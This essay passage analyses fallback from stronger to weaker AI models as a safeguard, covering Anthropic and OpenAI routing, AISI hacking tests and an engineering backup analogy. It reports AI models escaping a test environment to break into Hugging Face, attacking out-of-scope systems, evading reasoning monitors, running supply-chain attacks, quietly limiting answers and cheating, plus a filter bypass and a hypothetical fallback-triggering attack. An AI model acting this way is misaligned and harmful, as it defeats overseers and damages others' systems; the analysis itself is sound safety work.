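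Fallback was central to Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos, and Fable has filters that pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, and argued that an answer from Opus is far better for users than a refusal. The filters deliberately catch many harmless requests too, and those mistakes matter less when the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

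At first, Anthropic handled requests for help developing advanced language models differently. Fable would limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologized and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). A hidden limit also weakens the model, but users who don't know about it may trust answers that are worse than they look.

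More of these arrangements have since appeared. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* with an OpenAI help page.

| Model | Flagged topic | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
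| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses, some AI development | Opus 5 answers |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The system blocks the request |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Hacking, biology | An extra check runs, and the user may be able to retry on the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna |

Anthropic uses Opus 5 as the fallback for Fable's biology questions, a role Opus 4.8 still had in June. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose Opus 5 because it cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable can. But Anthropic considers Opus 5 too strong at hacking to answer the riskiest requests itself, so it needs a fallback for those. The company therefore has to judge whether each model is weak enough for each kind of task, and judge again whenever its models improve.

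OpenAI's newer arrangement relies less on automatic switching. While the extra check runs, users can wait or choose Luna, which does not use the check. Luna still has other safeguards, but here too the weaker model gets less scrutiny.

The latest Claude models are still split into public and restricted versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong safeguards on hacking and biology in the public version.

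### Sending distressed users to a stronger model

In September 2025, OpenAI took the opposite approach for people in distress, saying it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In the company's tests, such models followed safety guidelines more consistently than its faster chat models and were harder to manipulate.

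Some GPT-4o users reacted strongly when they noticed the switch. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

A suicidal user needs a model that notices what is wrong and responds well, and a weaker model may be worse at both. But capability alone does not guarantee a good response. Turning on reasoning made harmful answers more common in the Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested. OpenAI credits a training method in which models learn to apply written safety rules as they reason.

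OpenAI also improved responses by updating ChatGPT's default model on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company then began sending some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which answers quickly, according to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*. Training for these conversations apparently made a faster model good enough to handle some of them.

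### Where weakness protects

The clearest evidence that a weaker model can be safer comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

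*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A record of 12 out of 12 implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor, so cost would not have deterred many attackers.

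AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could do with Astra. But switching off the safeguards helps in judging a fallback, because it shows how much protection comes from the model's weakness alone. Replacing Astra with Sol would have prevented every successful attack on this network in the test.

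Results differ on less demanding targets. The security company Irregular tested both models on three sets of hacking challenges and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The Atomic suite has 22 narrower tasks, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. The table compares the two models on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy.

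| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Sol succeeded less often than Astra, but often enough to be dangerous. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, in an earlier round of tests, Sol found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. The even older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so falling back to it would not have removed that ability.

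A fallback's weakness helps only with tasks that the newer model can do and the older one cannot. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives this rationale for Anthropic's arrangement, reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That seems to be right for many attacks. Anthropic's own evaluation found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and that Fable with fallback performed about as well as Opus.

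One well-known request fell outside that gap. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported bypassing its filters. They had prompted it to find several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

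Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can do the same task, so its being a weaker model adds no protection here. Anthropic considers the task routine defensive work, so the practical risk is probably small. Still, a company cannot assume that its fallback model is unable to do a task just because a filter blocks that task on a stronger model.

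### Backups that engineers can verify

Safety engineers have long used simple systems as backups for complex ones, but they have a stronger reason to trust the backups. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller runs a machine most of the time because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A third component monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the machine.

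A train can illustrate the idea. Suppose the complex controller chooses the speed, and the backup does nothing except brake at a rate *a*. At speed *v*, the backup can stop the train before an obstacle at distance *D* only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

With *a* = 1 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the train needs 200 meters to stop. If the monitor checks once a second and the complex controller can accelerate at 1 m/s², the train could travel 20.5 meters between checks and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 220.5 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore switch controllers while the obstacle is at least 241 meters away. As long as it does, engineers can let the complex controller do anything, even if they don't understand how it works.

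The guarantee holds only within stated limits. It fails if ice weakens the brakes or the monitor misjudges the distance, but engineers know which assumptions to check. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747, which were simpler and had been used in flight for decades.

A weaker language model has no comparable guarantee. Nobody can write down the condition that its answers must meet in every conversation, let alone prove that they meet it. Opus 4.8 is also far from simple, and its safety record comes from tests and use. The component that decides when to switch is a trained classifier that makes mistakes. The AI arrangement does share Simplex's timing, because the filter usually acts before the stronger model has finished a dangerous answer. In the GPT-4o rollback, however, OpenAI switched only after users had encountered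 the problem.

### The argument from feeds to AI

Someone might argue that if switching off a feed's ranking removes the harm, switching to a less optimized AI model should do the same. Either switch works only if five premises are true. For each premise, the table lists a finding from feeds and shows whether the matching AI case rests on evidence or only on reasoning.

| Premise | Finding from feeds | AI case |
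|---|---|---|
| The harm comes from what the switch removes | About half of political posts in chronological Twitter feeds were still angry | Evidence: GPT-4o, and break-ins by weaker models |
| The removed part did not also protect people | Untrustworthy sources' share of Facebook feeds rose by 69% | Evidence: tests of older models' safeguards |
| The harm does not persist afterwards | Removing ranking on X did not undo the shift in opinions | Mostly reasoning |
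| Users do not go elsewhere | Some Instagram users moved to TikTok and YouTube | Evidence that alternatives exist, reasoning about their use |
| The result holds when everyone switches | No experiment has tested this | Reasoning |

The GPT-4o update supports the premise that the harm comes from what switching to a fallback model removes, because the behavior appeared with the update and OpenAI says the earlier version was more balanced. But the rollback removed only an increase in sycophancy. Huang and Cai found that most models already tended to reverse their verdicts under pressure before any training on human approval.

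Other cases count against it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, but Astra was not. OpenAI reported that in a separate AISI test that summer, models attacked systems outside the permitted range in 19 cases, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models. If OpenAI had found a problem in Astra and fallen back to Sol, it would have returned to a model that had been involved in both incidents.

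Sources disagree on whether Astra or Sol behaves better. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning, mostly in tests that told it to try.

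A rough calculation shows how a weaker model's lower capability can offset its worse behavior. If Sol tries something harmful twice as often as Astra, as the flags might suggest, and each succeeds at its CyScenarioBench rate, then Sol succeeds 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 times for every 0.59 times Astra does, or almost as often. Against a network like Zero Energy, Sol would not succeed at all. The calculation combines results from tests of different things, so it doesn't estimate real risk, but it suggests that a weaker model's advantage could depend heavily on how well defended its surroundings are.

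Falling back to a weaker or earlier AI model often removes protections, as removing ranking did for feeds. Anthropic had an automated attacker spend 400 turns trying to get each model to complete a short hacking task, and Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. One of those models, Opus 4.6, has no safeguards that block hacking requests. An outside tester also found Fable 5 the most robust model it had tried, ahead of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenAI has also strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February, and says that Astra refuses more robustly.

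These results come from the companies or their partners, and they partly reflect filters outside the model. Because these filters are separate, a company can use its newest ones with its oldest model, whereas a feed that switches to chronological order loses its demotions along with its ranking. Refusal training is harder to transfer because it is part of the model itself. A careful fallback would therefore combine an older model with current filters, although those filters would block some requests that the older model could have answered safely.

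The effects of a stronger model could persist after a weaker one takes over. On X, ranking probably still affected people's chronological feeds through the accounts they had followed. With a chatbot, the conversation could have a similar effect. When Claude falls back to an older model, that model continues the same conversation and may read earlier answers, files and saved memories. If the stronger model has flattered a user for an hour, the older one might continue in the same tone. This is untested, as nobody appears to have measured how often it happens with these fallbacks.

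The effects of actions persist more obviously, since switching models does not recover stolen data or restore a deleted file. Fortune reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened. By then, a fallback could only have prevented further damage. In Sha's terms, the machine had already left the region from which the backup could recover it.

**Users may be able to go elsewhere.** When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from two other companies, both produced the demonstration that had caused the alarm. People can also download some models and run them without the developer's filters. In 2025 those models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking ability. AISI later found a smaller gap, though its data did not cover the most recent jumps by closed models.

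None of this shows how many blocked users leave. Determined attackers have the strongest reason to leave, and a fallback may do little to keep them. Other users are probably more likely to stay if they get a decent answer from an older model than if they get a refusal. Since the filters catch many harmless requests, keeping these users could matter more for whether a company is willing to keep strict filters than for any single attack.

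**The result holds when everyone switches.** Fallbacks now handle a small minority of conversations, on a few topics, but an emergency could force a company to move all its users to an older model at once. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026. The export controls applied to foreign nationals, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone from 12 June. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

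The suspension could have served as a natural experiment, but Anthropic's account gives no figures on how work or misuse changed. Organizations that defend important software also lost access to Mythos 5. If these defenders fall back on weaker models while attackers keep using other companies' models, everyone who depends on the defenders could become less safe, including people who had never used either suspended model. An experiment on individual users would miss this harm.

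A general fallback would also give the older model harder tasks than it usually handles today, and Thaman's results suggest that this could lead it to cheat more. Today's arrangements do not test this, because they send the older model requests on only a few topics.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A chronological feed follows a rule anyone can inspect. An outsider who knows which accounts a person follows and when they posted can work out exactly what should appear, and can predict that accounts that post constantly will take up more space. The feed resembles Sha's simple controller in this respect, though nobody has verified that the feed's results are good for people. A weaker language model has billions of parameters, and its developers learn what it will do mainly by trying it. If even an inspectable rule had effects that surprised people, there is less reason to be confident about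 a model.

Attackers pose a problem that did not arise in the feed studies. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can find out which model takes over flagged requests, because Anthropic labels the answer with that model's name. They could then work out in advance how to get past its safeguards, perhaps by using it directly, and trigger the fallback on purpose. This attack is hypothetical, and Anthropic has good reasons to keep the label, since users had objected to hidden switching. But a fallback still needs safeguards that can withstand people deliberately trying to reach it.

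The feed experiments also measured small changes in average attitudes, whereas the worst AI risks are rare and severe. If a system caused a disaster for one person in 100,000 during an experiment, a study with 23,000 participants, about the size of the Facebook one, would have a 79 percent chance of recording none (0.99999^23,000 ≈ 0.79). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Twelve attempts on a simulated network are therefore too few to establish that an earlier model is safe, even though they can reveal that its successor is dangerous.

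The comparison with feeds understates how much safer weaker models can be when a harm takes skill to cause. A crude rule can show someone an insulting post as well as a good model can. But breaking into a hardened network takes a lot of skill, and a model below some level of ability will fail. Such a model can be much safer for this kind of harm even if its objective is no better. The feed experiments could not detect such a threshold.
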